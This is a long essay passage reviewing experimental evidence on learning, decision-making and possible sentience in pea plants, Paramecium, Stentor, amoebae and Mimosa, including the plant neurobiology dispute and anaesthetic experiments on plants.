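Theories of animal foraging predict that which pot is better should depend on the average nutrient supply. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016), a press release about the study, explains this with money. A guaranteed $800 is normally better than a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing, but only the coin toss could get a stranded traveller home if they need $900. Likewise, a plant in very poor soil cannot thrive on the average supply, so it may do better in a pot that is sometimes rich, while a plant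 in good soil has more to lose from variation.

As predicted, the plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the steady pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. *Beyond average*, a conference abstract on an experiment of the same design, reports that plants with low energy reserves grew 25% more root in the variable pot, while those with high reserves grew 58% more in the steady one.

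Schmid (2016), in *Decision-Making*, described this as a rational decision of a kind that researchers rarely observe in animals. Dener and colleagues were more cautious, noting that nitrogen's effects on growth, both in each root and across the whole plant, might explain some of the result even if plants had not evolved to deal with variation.

An invented example shows how this could work in each root. Suppose that extra nutrients have little effect on growth at first, then a large effect, then little effect again once the root has plenty. Concentrations of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce weekly growth of 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7. The variable pot spends half its weeks at zero and half at twice the average concentration.

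| Average concentration | Growth in the steady pot | Growth in the variable pot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2 |
| 4 | 6 | (0 + 7) ÷ 2 = 3.5 |

The researchers found that roots grew more in the variable pot when the average concentration was low, and more in the steady pot when it was high. This pattern could arise if each root responded only to the concentration around it in a given week, without the plant measuring variation or comparing the two pots. To distinguish this explanation from a real sensitivity to variation, researchers could measure root growth at each steady concentration, use the results to predict growth in a variable pot, and check whether the plants depart from that prediction.

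*Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* points out that "risk" in this field means variation in a reward, not danger. Neither pot harmed the peas, so the experiment did not test whether they would accept harm for a reward. The faster reopening of *Mimosa* leaves in dim light comes closer to such a test, since a plant that reopens early gains light but may expose its leaves to danger. But a shortage of light could speed up reopening without the plant weighing light against danger.

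A direct test in peas would put extra nutrients and a harmful amount of salt in the same pot, then vary each separately. If the roots grew into the salty pot only when it contained enough nutrients, peas would show the same kind of trade-off as *Physarum*. The combined effects of salt and nutrients on each root, simply added together, might again be enough to explain it.

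## Associative learning in single cells and pea plants

Associative learning, one of the eight criteria, requires an organism to respond to a stimulus that matters only because of what has accompanied it before. A slime mould that retreats from light and a pea root that grows into richer soil are responding to things that affect them directly.

In the standard example of associative learning, Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome shortly before their food arrived, and after enough repetitions they salivated at the sound alone. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) defines this process, Pavlovian conditioning, as one in which an initially neutral stimulus comes to produce a response because it reliably predicts something attractive or unpleasant. Psychologists call the sound the conditioned stimulus and the food the unconditioned stimulus,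 but "cue" and "outcome" are simpler names.

### The controls that conditioning needs

If a person hears a click before each of ten electric shocks and begins to flinch at the click, they may have learned that the click comes before a shock. Or the shocks may have made them more likely to flinch at any sound, which would be sensitisation. Psychologists call it pseudoconditioning when a response to a cue grows for a reason like this, without a learned link between the cue and what follows it.

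Experimenters use several comparison groups to tell the two apart:

| Group | What it receives | What a growing response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cue alone | The cue, never the outcome | Exposure to the cue is enough |
| Outcome alone | The outcome, then the cue in a final test | Sensitisation |
| Unpaired | Both, always at separate times | The two stimuli have an effect without any link between them |
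| Random | Both, each at random times | The same as for the unpaired group |

The random group addresses an objection that the psychologist Robert Rescorla raised in 1967. An animal in the unpaired group might learn that the cue means no shock is coming. It would then respond less to the cue, and the trained group would look better by comparison. With random timing, the cue doesn't predict whether a shock is coming.

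Another check is to present two cues and follow only one with the outcome. Sensitisation should increase the response to both. Because sensitisation fades, the control group should also receive the cue at least as soon after the last outcome as the trained group does.

Research on *Paramecium*, a free-swimming ciliate, shows why such checks matter. In 1940, French reported that *Paramecium* got faster over repeated trials at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards. Some researchers thought the cell had linked swimming down with relief from touching the walls. Hinkle and Wood later tried a similar test on *Stentor*, and the cells swam down more and more often even when the exit was at the top, so the change was not caused by swimming down successfully.

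### Gelber's baited wire

Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium* as a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University. She lowered a wire into a dish of cells for 15 seconds at a time. She coated the wire with bacteria on every third trial and left it clean on the others. After the last trial, she lowered a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it.

After training, more cells clung to the clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, Gelber gave one group only clean wires, and its response did not increase, so exposure to the wire was not enough. In later work, the trained response lasted for up to 12 hours. At three hours, it was present if she had spaced the trials out but not if they had been close together. Many animals also remember better after spaced training.

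Gelber's first two experiments, from 1952, had a cue-alone group but no group that received bacteria without the wire. Her critics focused on this gap. In 1957, the psychologist Donald Jensen argued that each baited wire left bacteria in the water. *Paramecium* gathers around bacteria, so the cells might have been responding to leftover food. Jensen took samples after training and found many more bacteria near the wire than far from it.

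Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used bacteria at concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Jensen answered that her stirring was too weak to disperse the bacteria. Gelber also showed that, after training, food on a wire drew a greater response than food alone. This suggests that the wire added to the response, but it might have done the same in untrained cells by giving them a surface to cling to.

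Katz and Deterline repeated the training and obtained Gelber's main result, but the response disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before another test. They concluded that the stirring had dispersed leftover bacteria.

Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that the cells may have stopped responding because stirring spread the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicted food. Animals also stop responding to a cue if the outcome becomes just as common without it. This is possible, but the cells would have had to revise what they had learned very quickly, and animals usually need repeated experience of the outcome without the cue. Leftover bacteria are a simpler explanation.

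The stirring might also have disturbed the cells themselves. The psychologist James McConnell pointed out that even an overtrained rat might not run its maze if someone had just shaken it. Katz and Deterline did not control for this.

Gelber's best evidence against the bacteria explanation was that trained cells did not approach the wire when tested in the dark. If they had been following chemicals from leftover bacteria, darkness should have made little difference. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* suggests that the cells might have been attracted to the wire's reflection or shadow. But it also notes that Katz and Deterline reproduced Gelber's findings when the entire experiment, including training, took place in the dark, where the cells could not have linked food with the sight of the wire.

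Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian conditioning. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism stuck because people were already inclined to think that single cells could not learn. He may well be right about how biologists received her work, which they largely forgot. But even if her critics were prejudiced, the bacteria in the dish could still explain her results, so "unresolved" seems a fairer verdict than "convincing".

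A better test would be to wash the trained cells, move them to a fresh dish and lower a clean wire into it, then do the same with cells that had received equal amounts of bacteria without the wire. Any leftover bacteria would stay in the old dish, so a stronger response in the trained cells would be hard to explain without learning.

### A vibration followed by a shock

A later experiment on *Paramecium* used no food and had much better controls. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, put single cells into glass tubes mounted on a loudspeaker. Each trial began with four seconds of vibration, with an electric shock during the last two. A shock makes *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin. The researchers recorded whether a cell did this in the first two seconds, before the shock.

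They needed a score that would measure a rise in responding over ten trials, rather than how often a cell responded overall. They gave each trial a 1 if the cell responded and a 0 if it did not, and multiplied the ten results by −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9. They then added up the products and divided by the square root of 330, which is about 18.2. A cell that responds on every trial scores zero, because its behaviour has not changed. A cell that responds only on the last five trials gets the highest possible score:

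(1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9) ÷ 18.2 ≈ 1.38

In the main comparison, each group had ten cells:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vibration and shock paired | 0.70 |
| Vibration and shock unpaired | −0.11 |
| Unpaired for ten trials | −0.02 |
| The same cells, then paired for ten trials | 0.39 |

Only the two scores for paired training were significantly above zero. The timing also makes sensitisation an unlikely explanation. Each vibration began seven seconds after a shock had ended in the unpaired group, and 16 seconds after in the paired group. If the shocks had made the cells more responsive in general, and this effect faded with time, the unpaired group should have responded more.

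Hennessey and colleagues also ran the random control that Rescorla had recommended, with 15 cells in each group. The paired cells responded significantly more to the vibration than the controls during training, and continued to do so when the shocks stopped. In another experiment, they alternated two frequencies of vibration and paired one with shock. The response increased only to that frequency.

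These controls are about as thorough as the table above requires, but *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* states that the experiment did not rule out pseudoconditioning. That is too strong a description of the whole study, although Hennessey and colleagues claimed only that pseudoconditioning could not fully explain their results.

The scoring method and the small groups are better reasons for caution. An experimenter judged each jerk or spin by eye, while the equipment clicked at the start of the vibration and of the shock. The researchers rescored the responses from video and got similar results, but anyone who knew how a cell had been trained could have had the same expectations when watching the video. In a memory test, trained cells did better after 24 hours than cells being trained for the first time, but each of these groups had only five cells.

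Other experiments on *Paramecium* with shocks or heat gave inconsistent results, according to Gershman and colleagues. Even so, the 1979 study is the best evidence considered here that a single cell can learn by association. It also fits the criterion on associative learning in form, because the cells appeared to link a neutral vibration with a harmful shock. Gelber's experiments used food rather than a harmful stimulus, so they would not meet that part of the criterion even if her interpretation were correct. A larger repeat with blind scoring would be more useful than further argument about either study.

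Researchers have also reported conditioning in amoebae, which crawl by extending parts of the cell. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019) used an electric field as the cue and a peptide that guides the cells' movement as the outcome. It reports that *Amoeba proteus* linked the two, and that the resulting pattern of movement lasted 44 minutes on average. A related species behaved similarly. According to the review *Cell Motility and Cancer*, the work covered more than 700 cells.

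Amoebae already move towards the negative electrode in a strong electric field, so when the field is used as a cue, the sign of learning has to be a change in direction. An amoeba might also continue in a direction it had already taken, so the important comparison is with cells that encounter the peptide without the field. Testing many cells makes chance a less likely explanation, but it cannot replace that comparison.

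### Pairing weak and strong taps on Stentor

In 2026, Gershman's group at Harvard reported in a preprint that *Stentor coeruleus* could learn by association. Earlier experiments with repeated taps had shown only that the cells habituate. In the new experiment, a weak tap was the cue and a strong tap was the outcome.

The group let dishes of a few dozen cells settle for several hours, then tapped the dishes from below. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the taps came in pairs, with a weak tap that made relatively few cells contract and a strong tap one second later. The pairs came every 45 seconds, about the time a cell needs to stretch out again.

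As the pairs were repeated, more cells contracted at the weak tap at first, and then fewer did. Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, a Russian news report, places both the rise and the fall within ten pairs, whereas Refractor places the fall after the first ten. Gershman told reporters that the rise did not occur when the cells received only weak taps.

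The comparison with weak taps alone shows that the strong taps matter, but not that the cells linked the weak and strong taps. If each strong tap made a cell more responsive to everything for a minute or so, the next weak tap would also produce more contractions. Neither news report describes a group that received unpaired taps, or strong taps alone before a weak test tap, so the reported evidence does not exclude sensitisation.

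A simple example shows that sensitisation and habituation together could produce the same curve. Suppose that 30% of cells contract at the first weak tap. Each strong tap then moves a general sensitisation halfway towards a maximum of 40 percentage points, while each pair also adds 4 points of habituation:

response = 30 + sensitisation − habituation

| Pair | Sensitisation | Habituation | Cells contracting at the weak tap |
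|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 35 | 12 | 53% |
| 6 | 39 | 20 | 49% |
| 8 | 40 | 28 | 42% |
| 10 | 40 | 36 | 34% |

The response rises and then falls, even though the sum includes no link between the weak tap and the strong one. If the cells receive only weak taps, there is no sensitisation and the response declines. The figures are invented, but they show why we cannot tell from the shape of the curve which of the two explanations is right.

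Association could also explain the curve. The cells might first learn that a strong tap follows a weak one, then habituate to both. Unpaired taps for a control group are hard to arrange, because a cell that has just contracted cannot contract again until it has stretched out. Pairs every 90 seconds would leave enough time. The control group would receive the same number of taps, but each weak tap would come 45 seconds after a strong one. Sensitisation should then be at least as strong in the control group as in the paired group, where each weak tap would come 89 seconds after the previous strong one. If the response to the weak tap still rose more in the paired group, the cells would probably have learned the association.

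The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Refractor reported it. Gershman told the outlet that the result surprised him because there had been no evidence for associative learning in *Stentor*, and evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. Rambler reports that the finding would make *Stentor* the first protist known to learn by association. (Protists are a loose group that includes ciliates, amoebae and slime moulds.) That claim leaves out the 1979 experiment on *Paramecium*, which had comparison groups that the reports on *Stentor* do not mention.

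Nobody knows where *Stentor* would store such a link. Gershman suspects the pressure-sensitive channels that also seem to change during habituation. Most neuroscientists think that animals learn by changing synapses, the connections between neurons, which a single cell lacks. But Gershman and colleagues list many molecules that take part in animal memory and also occur in ciliates, including the calcium-binding protein calmodulin. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that networks of chemical reactions can in principle perform the same computations as networks of neurons. These arguments answer the objection that a cell without synapses could not learn by association, but the evidence that any cell does so still has to come from the behavioural experiments.

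### Wind and light in a pea maze

Plants, like single cells, have no synapses. Experimenters had tried to condition them since the 1960s, but most found no learning, and the studies that claimed to find it lacked adequate controls. In 2016, Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, calls their study the most convincing report of conditioning in plants up to that time.

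Gagliano and colleagues grew each seedling beneath a Y-shaped tube, so that it had to grow into one arm or the other. They used a blue lamp as the outcome, because peas grow towards light, and a small fan as the cue. In pilot tests, all 20 plants grew towards a stationary lamp, while 30 plants with lamps on both sides showed no preference for the side with a fan.

The training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan blew for an hour before the lamp came on. Both ran for half an hour, then the fan stopped and the lamp stayed on for another half hour. The fan and lamp were always in the same arm for some plants and always in opposite arms for others. The researchers moved the lamp from side to side between sessions so the plants could not keep growing in one direction.

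On the fourth day there was no light. Control plants had no fan either, and all of them grew towards the arm where the lamp had last been. For the other plants, the researchers placed the fan so that it "predicted" light in the opposite arm. The fan went in that opposite arm for plants trained with wind and light together, and in the arm where the lamp had last been for plants trained with the two apart. About two-thirds of the plants with a fan grew where it predicted light.

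A simple attraction to wind cannot explain both results, because one group grew towards the fan and the other grew away from it. Each trained group also differed significantly from its controls.

Another possible explanation, which Markel calls "fan-induced amnesia", is that the wind disrupts the plant's growth towards the last light, so that it enters either arm at random. The control plants had no wind on the test day, so they would all still grow towards the last light. Trained plants would then differ from controls even if they had learned nothing about the fan.

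The results do not clearly rule out chance. In the first experiment, the reported P values correspond to 8 of 13 plants following the prediction in one group and 9 of 13 in the other, or 17 of 26 (65%) overall. Tossing a coin 26 times would produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time. Markel's summary includes another 18 trained plants from a second experiment. If two-thirds of all 44 plants followed the prediction, the probability of a split at least that uneven would fall to about 5%, which is still only borderline evidence.

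A better control would keep the fan on during the test but stop it from predicting where the light will appear. The researchers could train some plants with the fan in the same arm as the lamp half the time and in the opposite arm the other half, then test them with the fan on. If wind merely disrupts growth, these plants should also split about evenly. Only plants trained with a consistent arrangement should follow the fan.

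### Markel's replication

Markel used the same maze dimensions, training schedule and reported light and fan intensities. His main changes were more plants, a stricter scoring procedure and a different set of preliminary controls.

In the original study, one experimenter set up the experiment and recorded the results, and the other judged the plants. In the replication, the experimenter removed the fans and lamps, placed the mazes in random order and left the room. An independent observer then scored the plants. A plant counted as having chosen an arm only if it had grown more than 5 mm into that arm and not at all into the other.

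The main comparisons were as follows:

| Training | 2016: trained and control plants | P | Markel: trained and control plants | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 13 and 10 | 0.0027 | 61 and 60 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 13 and 9 | 0.0017 | 42 and 40 | 0.387 |

Neither group of trained plants differed significantly from its controls, so Markel found no evidence of learning. But the control plants also behaved differently from those in 2016. They should all have grown towards the last light, but showed only a slight tendency to do so. In an extra control with a moving lamp and no fan, the directions in which 27 plants grew did not differ significantly from an even split.

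This weakens the replication as a test of learning. The sign of learning is that plants turn away from the last light in response to the fan, which is harder to detect if many untrained plants turn away anyway. The difference could come from the peas, since Markel could not obtain the original variety, Massey Gem, and used Green Arrow instead. He also used different models of lamp and fan.

The replication is still some evidence against a large learned effect under these conditions. Suppose that 60% of control plants grew towards the last light, and that two-thirds of trained plants followed the fan, as they did in 2016. With 60 plants in each group, the experiment would have had roughly an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. However, the replication does not show why the original controls were so consistent.

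Markel also tested whether the fan itself attracted or repelled the plants, and found no significant effect. This supports the use of wind as a neutral cue. However, the experiment cannot test the amnesia explanation, because these plants were not reliably growing towards the last light and so there was little directed growth for the wind to disrupt.

Another difficulty is that Markel counted only 283 of the 480 plants tested, excluding about 40% because they had grown too fast or too slowly. This does not necessarily bias the comparison, but anyone repeating the experiment should check whether training changes how many plants are excluded.

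Gagliano and colleagues published a comment on the replication in the journal eLife in 2020. A defence of their result could reasonably start with the control plants, because a laboratory cannot easily test whether wind redirects growth towards light unless its plants reliably grow towards light. But their claim also needs support from another laboratory. When Markel published, no laboratory, including the original one, had reported a successful replication.

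Markel asked for the original authors' help with another attempt using the same supplier, lamps and fans, which would be the sensible next step. The researchers should first confirm that untrained plants grow towards the last light, then add the control group in which the fan does not predict the light. Until someone obtains the effect under those conditions, associative learning in peas remains an interesting claim with weak evidence.

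### One learned link and open-ended learning

Even a convincing replication would establish only a simple kind of association. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of learning and consciousness, distinguish limited from unlimited associative learning. A cell that learns to avoid a vibration because a shock follows it has limited associative learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka do not treat this as a sign of consciousness. They reserve that role for unlimited associative learning, a more open-ended ability that combines several skills:

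- **Compound cues:** the animal can learn about a new combination of features, such as a red square that predicts a shock when neither red circles nor green squares do.
- **Chains of links:** having learned that a tone predicts food, it can learn that a light predicts the tone, and respond to the light.
- **Gaps in time:** it can link a cue with an outcome that begins after the cue has ended.
- **Changes of value:** it can quickly change how it responds to a cue when the outcome becomes better or worse.

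"Unlimited" means that the animal can keep building on what it has learned, so the range of possible links is very large, but it does not mean that the animal can learn anything. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal with this whole set of skills must combine different features, hold them for a time and assign them a value, and that conscious experience also involves these processes. Their proposal concerns consciousness in general, so it takes further argument to conclude that such an animal has good or bad feelings.

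The experiments on single cells and peas barely address the items on this list. Hennessey and colleagues showed that *Paramecium* could respond differently to two frequencies, but each was a single simple cue. The trained response also faded when the shocks stopped, and the cells readily relearned it, which shows some flexibility but much less than adjusting to a new value without retraining. The pea experiment had no gap between the two cues, because the fan was still blowing when the lamp came on. The *Stentor* experiment had a one-second gap between taps, so it might satisfy that item if better controls confirmed that the cells had learned the link between them.

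No single-celled organism or plant considered here has shown unlimited associative learning. *Paramecium* would be a good organism in which to test whether one learned association can be built on another, since it has the strongest evidence for a first association. Researchers could train cells to respond to a vibration by pairing it with shock, then stop the shocks and pair a flash of light with the vibration. The trained cells would have formed the second association if they began to jerk backwards at the flash and cells that had received the flash and vibration unpaired did not.

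## Plant neurobiology, anaesthetics and the claim that plants feel

Stefano Mancuso, who co-wrote the 2014 study of *Mimosa*, was also one of six scientists who named plant neurobiology in 2006. This research programme studies plant signalling and behaviour with concepts taken from neuroscience. Some of its supporters have suggested that plants are conscious. They cite as evidence that ether, which makes a surgical patient unconscious, also stops a *Mimosa* leaf from folding. Critics reply that plants have no neurons, and supporters answer that they never said plants had any. The two sides fail to address each other's arguments partly because they are arguing about different claims.

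### Four claims about plants

- **Electrical signalling:** plant cells produce electrical pulses, some of which travel to other parts of the plant.
- **Information processing:** what a plant does depends on how several signals combine, such as how many have arrived.
- **Cognition:** plants learn, remember or solve problems in ways that resemble what animals do.
- **Sentience:** plants have experiences that feel good or bad to them.

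Electrical signalling and information processing do not by themselves show that plants feel. A doorbell signals electrically and a pocket calculator processes information, but nobody supposes that either feels anything. Even good evidence of cognition in plants would leave their sentience open, because an organism might learn without feeling.

Biologists on both sides of the debate accept that plants signal electrically, and few would deny that plants process information. Whether plants have cognition depends heavily on the definition of cognition. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) quotes the biologist Anthony Trewavas, who defined plant intelligence as "adaptively variable growth and development during the lifetime of the individual". By that definition, a houseplant that bends towards a window is intelligent. The philosopher Paco Calvo wrote in 2007 that plant neurobiology treats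 plants as information-processing networks of cells, and that readers could keep the words "neuron" and "intelligence" for animals if they wished. His description does not address whether plants feel.

Other supporters, Baluška and Yokawa (2021), go further in *Anaesthetics and plants*, writing that neuron-like electrical signalling joins a plant's body into a unit that acts as a "cognitive self". Each step from signalling to a self needs its own evidence. Nick (2021), in *Sensitive or sentient*, an editorial on the dispute, recommends distinguishing sensitivity from sentience. Plants are certainly sensitive, since they detect and respond to a great deal, but whether they are sentient is a separate question.

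### The quarrel over the name

The comparison between plants and brains is much older than the term "plant neurobiology". In 1880, Charles Darwin and his son Francis wrote that the tip of a root acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals", because it responds to several kinds of stimuli and directs how the neighbouring parts bend. They also noted that plants have no nerves or central nervous system. The subject became disreputable in the 1970s, after the bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants* claimed that plants could read minds and liked Beethoven. Pecere thinks this left scientists biased against research on plant cognition.

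Brenner, Mancuso, the cell biologist František Baluška and three others proposed the field of plant neurobiology in 2006, partly to counter what they saw as self-censorship among scientists. The next year, Alpi and 35 other scientists responded with a letter, "Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?" They objected that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and doubted that the borrowed terms would help anyone understand plants. Baluška and Yokawa reply that nobody had claimed that plants have true neurons or neuronal synapses. That correction is fair, but the critics had some reason to raise the matter, since Baluška and two colleagues had published a paper on "plant synapses" in 2005.

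In 2009, the society that represented the field dropped "neurobiology" from its name and became the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior, Mongabay reports. The dispute continued, increasingly over consciousness. *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attack on the idea that plants are conscious. Six of its eight authors had signed the 2007 letter.

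Taiz and colleagues took their criteria for consciousness from Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who had surveyed the brains and behaviour of many kinds of animals. Only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) met the criteria. Taiz and colleagues concluded that plants, which have nothing comparable to even the simplest of these brains, are extremely unlikely to be conscious. They also rejected the idea of a brain in the root tip, because the processes that regulate a plant occur throughout the plant. They wrote that the comparison with a brain would no longer explain anything if it were applied to the whole plant. Taiz also criticised the shaking test in *Mimosa* and the controls in the pea experiments, according to the press release *Plants don't think, they grow* (2019).

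Calvo and Trewavas called the argument circular. With Baluška and Mancuso, they published a reply entitled "Consciousness facilitates plant behavior". But Baluška also co-wrote a study of Venus flytraps under ether that includes the sentence "We do not claim that plants feel pain" (quoted in Botany One's *Anaesthetic blocks trap closure and wounding response in Venus flytraps*). These positions are compatible, since a being could in principle be conscious without feeling pain, so it matters which claim someone is defending. Taiz and several allies continued the argument in *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2021), which answers 12 claims made for plant consciousness and warns that such claims could misdirect research funding and government policy.

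### What electrical signals do in plants

The Venus flytrap, a carnivorous plant, has the electrical pulses most like those of a nerve. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, describe how an insect sets one off:

1. The insect bends one of the trap's six trigger hairs by more than about three degrees.
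2. Pressure-sensitive channels open at the base of the hair and calcium enters the cells. The voltage across the cell membrane begins to rise from about −120 millivolts.
3. If the voltage passes about −100 millivolts, negatively charged ions flow out and it shoots up to about −20. This is the action potential.
4. The action potential and a wave of calcium spread across the trap.

Two action potentials close the trap. Further ones start the production of jasmonate, a hormone that plants also use in defence, and after five the trap makes digestive enzymes. Researchers call this counting, and it is a clear case of information processing. A leaky bucket, like the one that models habituation in *Stentor*, could do it without anything like arithmetic if each action potential added some water and each response began at its own water level.

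In an animal's nerve, an action potential begins when sodium rushes into the cell through voltage-gated sodium channels, which plants lack. It lasts about a thousandth of a second, and many neurons can fire hundreds of times a second. The flytrap's action potential lasts about a second, and the trap can produce at most one per second. In most other plants, action potentials last more than a minute, and experimenters cannot trigger them repeatedly. According to *Potassium extrusion by plant cells*, a 2024 review, only a few seed plants seem able to transmit action potentials at all.

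Plants also send signals when wounded. In the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*, damaged cells release glutamate, which opens channels called glutamate receptor-like proteins (GLRs). Calcium enters, and electrical and calcium signals travel to other leaves, which then make jasmonate and prepare their defences. Mutants without working versions of certain GLRs still respond at the wound, but the signals do not reach the other leaves. *Touch, light, wounding* (Pavlovič, 2024) describes recent evidence that an enzyme released by the wound also moves through the plant's veins and helps to trigger the distant response.

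Glutamate is also the main substance that neurons in the human brain use to excite one another, but a neuron releases it across a tiny gap onto particular cells. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Pecere quotes, describes the interactions in nervous systems as "fast, targeted, and directional". In the flytrap, a touch on one hair sends a signal across the whole surface, and the other hairs respond too. When Scherzer and colleagues applied glutamate to a trap, a fast wave of calcium crossed it, followed by a slower one along the veins at about 0.3 millimetres a second. The slower wave would take more than five minutes to travel 10 centimetres. Even in the slow nerve fibres that carry a dull ache in humans, a signal would travel that far in about a tenth of a second.

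The difference in speed is weak evidence against plant feeling, because nobody knows how fast a process must be to produce a feeling. The lack of targeted, two-way connections in plants may matter more. Pain in the human brain involves many regions that exchange signals, whereas Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020) write in *Anesthetics and plants* that electrical signals in plants go one way, with no known feedback. If that is correct, a plant has no obvious means of combining signals of damage into a single state. But their only support for the claim is a personal communication from another scientist, so it needs a published test.

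### Putting plants under ether

Experimenters anaesthetised plants soon after surgeons began to anaesthetise people. In October 1848, two years after the first public operation under ether, Marcet reported an experiment with chloroform to a scientific society in Geneva. Marcet's *On the Action of Chloroform on the Sensitive Plant (Mimosa Pudica)* reports that one or two drops on a leaf stalk made the leaf droop and its leaflets close, and that nearby leaves then did the same. When the leaves reopened, they hardly responded to touch for some hours. The French physiologist Claude Bernard did similar experiments with ether and in 1878 concluded that all living things can sense and be anaesthetised.

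Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues revived this work with modern methods in *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements, affect endocytic vesicle recycling* (2017). They filmed plants before, during and after exposure to anaesthetics and recorded electrical signals from the surface of Venus flytraps. The table gives the main results. Some doses and times come from LeMieux's *General Anesthesia Works on Plants, Too* (2017), IFLScience's *Scientists discover that plants respond to anesthetics too* and Scientific American's *Plants, Like People, Succumb to Anesthesia*.

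| Plant | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Mimosa* | 15% ether vapour for an hour | Leaves did not fold when stroked with a paintbrush |
| *Mimosa* | Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, through the roots | Leaves stopped responding after about five hours |
| Venus flytrap | 15% ether vapour for an hour | Trap did not close when its hairs were touched, but recovered 15 minutes after the ether was removed |
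| Cape sundew | 15% ether | Leaves stopped moving, but later recovered |
| Pea tendrils | Ether at the concentration used on flytraps | Tendrils stopped moving |
| Garden cress | Anaesthetics | Seeds germinated poorly and seedlings made less chlorophyll |
| *Arabidopsis* roots | All the anaesthetics tested | Cells recycled their membranes abnormally and had an altered balance of reactive oxygen |

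The flytrap did not close under ether because its action potentials disappeared. They returned afterwards. The recordings did not show whether the trigger hair had stopped detecting touch or the signal had failed to leave it.

Scherzer and colleagues answered this with flytraps genetically engineered to glow when calcium rose in their cells. They bent a trigger hair once a minute while ether filled the chamber. After two minutes, the wave of calcium reached only the area around the hairs. After four, the base of the touched hair still lit up almost as brightly as before, but the signal went no further. When fresh air replaced the ether, the wave began to return after about seven minutes and recovered fully about four minutes later. Glutamate applied directly to an anaesthetised trap did not set off a wave either.

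The flytrap can therefore detect a touch under ether, but the signal does not reach the tissue that closes the trap. Pavlovič reports a similar pattern in wounded *Arabidopsis*. Under ether, the damaged leaf still made about a quarter of the usual amount of jasmonate, but no electrical or calcium signal reached the other leaves. Scherzer and colleagues suspect that ether blocks a GLR channel. Pavlovič thinks this is likely but notes that the effect might be indirect.

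### Loss of movement and loss of feeling

Baluška and Yokawa note that anaesthesia takes away awareness in humans and write that this "could also be hypothesised to occur for plants". Draguhn and colleagues answer that anaesthetics can disturb the membrane, ion channels and structural protein tubes of almost any cell. In an animal with a complex brain, these disturbances also disrupt the coordination between groups of neurons, which causes the loss of consciousness. A plant can undergo the same cellular changes without ever having been conscious. They add that if plants reacted chemically to antidepressants, nobody would conclude that the plants had been depressed.

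The results of Yokawa and colleagues fit this explanation well. Anaesthetics also interfered with the germination of cress seeds and the production of chlorophyll. Neither process is a response to touch or injury, so anaesthetics must do much more to plants than block their senses. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2026) gives another example, in which ether inhibited the plants' normal bending towards light by disrupting the movement of auxin, a growth hormone.

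Even in a human, losing movement does not show that a feeling was lost. A patient given only a muscle relaxant lies still but may feel the whole operation. Doctors know that ether removes pain because patients can report afterwards what they felt, which a *Mimosa* cannot do.

Ether would stop *Mimosa* leaves from folding whether or not the plant could feel, because it blocks the electrical signal that makes them fold. The result is about equally likely either way, so the ratio that measures the strength of a marker is close to 1, and the finding should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether plants are sentient.

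Drugs with more specific targets could be more informative. Ketamine anaesthetises people mainly by blocking one type of glutamate receptor. According to Pavlovič, it weakened and shortened the electrical signals in wounded *Arabidopsis* but did not stop the response in other leaves or prevent flytraps from closing. Plant glutamate receptor-like proteins (GLRs) lack two of the amino acids to which ketamine binds in the human receptor, which may explain why it has so little effect.

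Lidocaine stops *Mimosa* leaves from folding but has no such effect on flytraps. Its effect on *Mimosa* is puzzling because lidocaine numbs a human tooth by blocking voltage-sensitive sodium channels in nerves, and plants lack these channels. The 2024 study *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* infers that lidocaine probably acts on something else in *Mimosa*, and notes that nobody has recorded whether it blocks the electrical signal or only the folding. These results suggest that a drug's effect on a plant depends on which molecules it binds there, regardless of how it affects awareness in humans.

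Baluška and Yokawa accept that anaesthetics affect many proteins, but say this is no reason to exclude plants from research on how anaesthetics work. They are right, because plants may help to identify which channels ether blocks, though this is not evidence that plants have any awareness.

Baluška had also given five reasons in 2016 why plants might feel pain. Draguhn and colleagues replied to each:

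| Reason | Reply |
|---|---|
| Stressed plants make ethylene and divinyl ether, which can act as anaesthetics | Ethylene is a hormone that regulates growth throughout a plant's life, and divinyl ether helps to resist disease |
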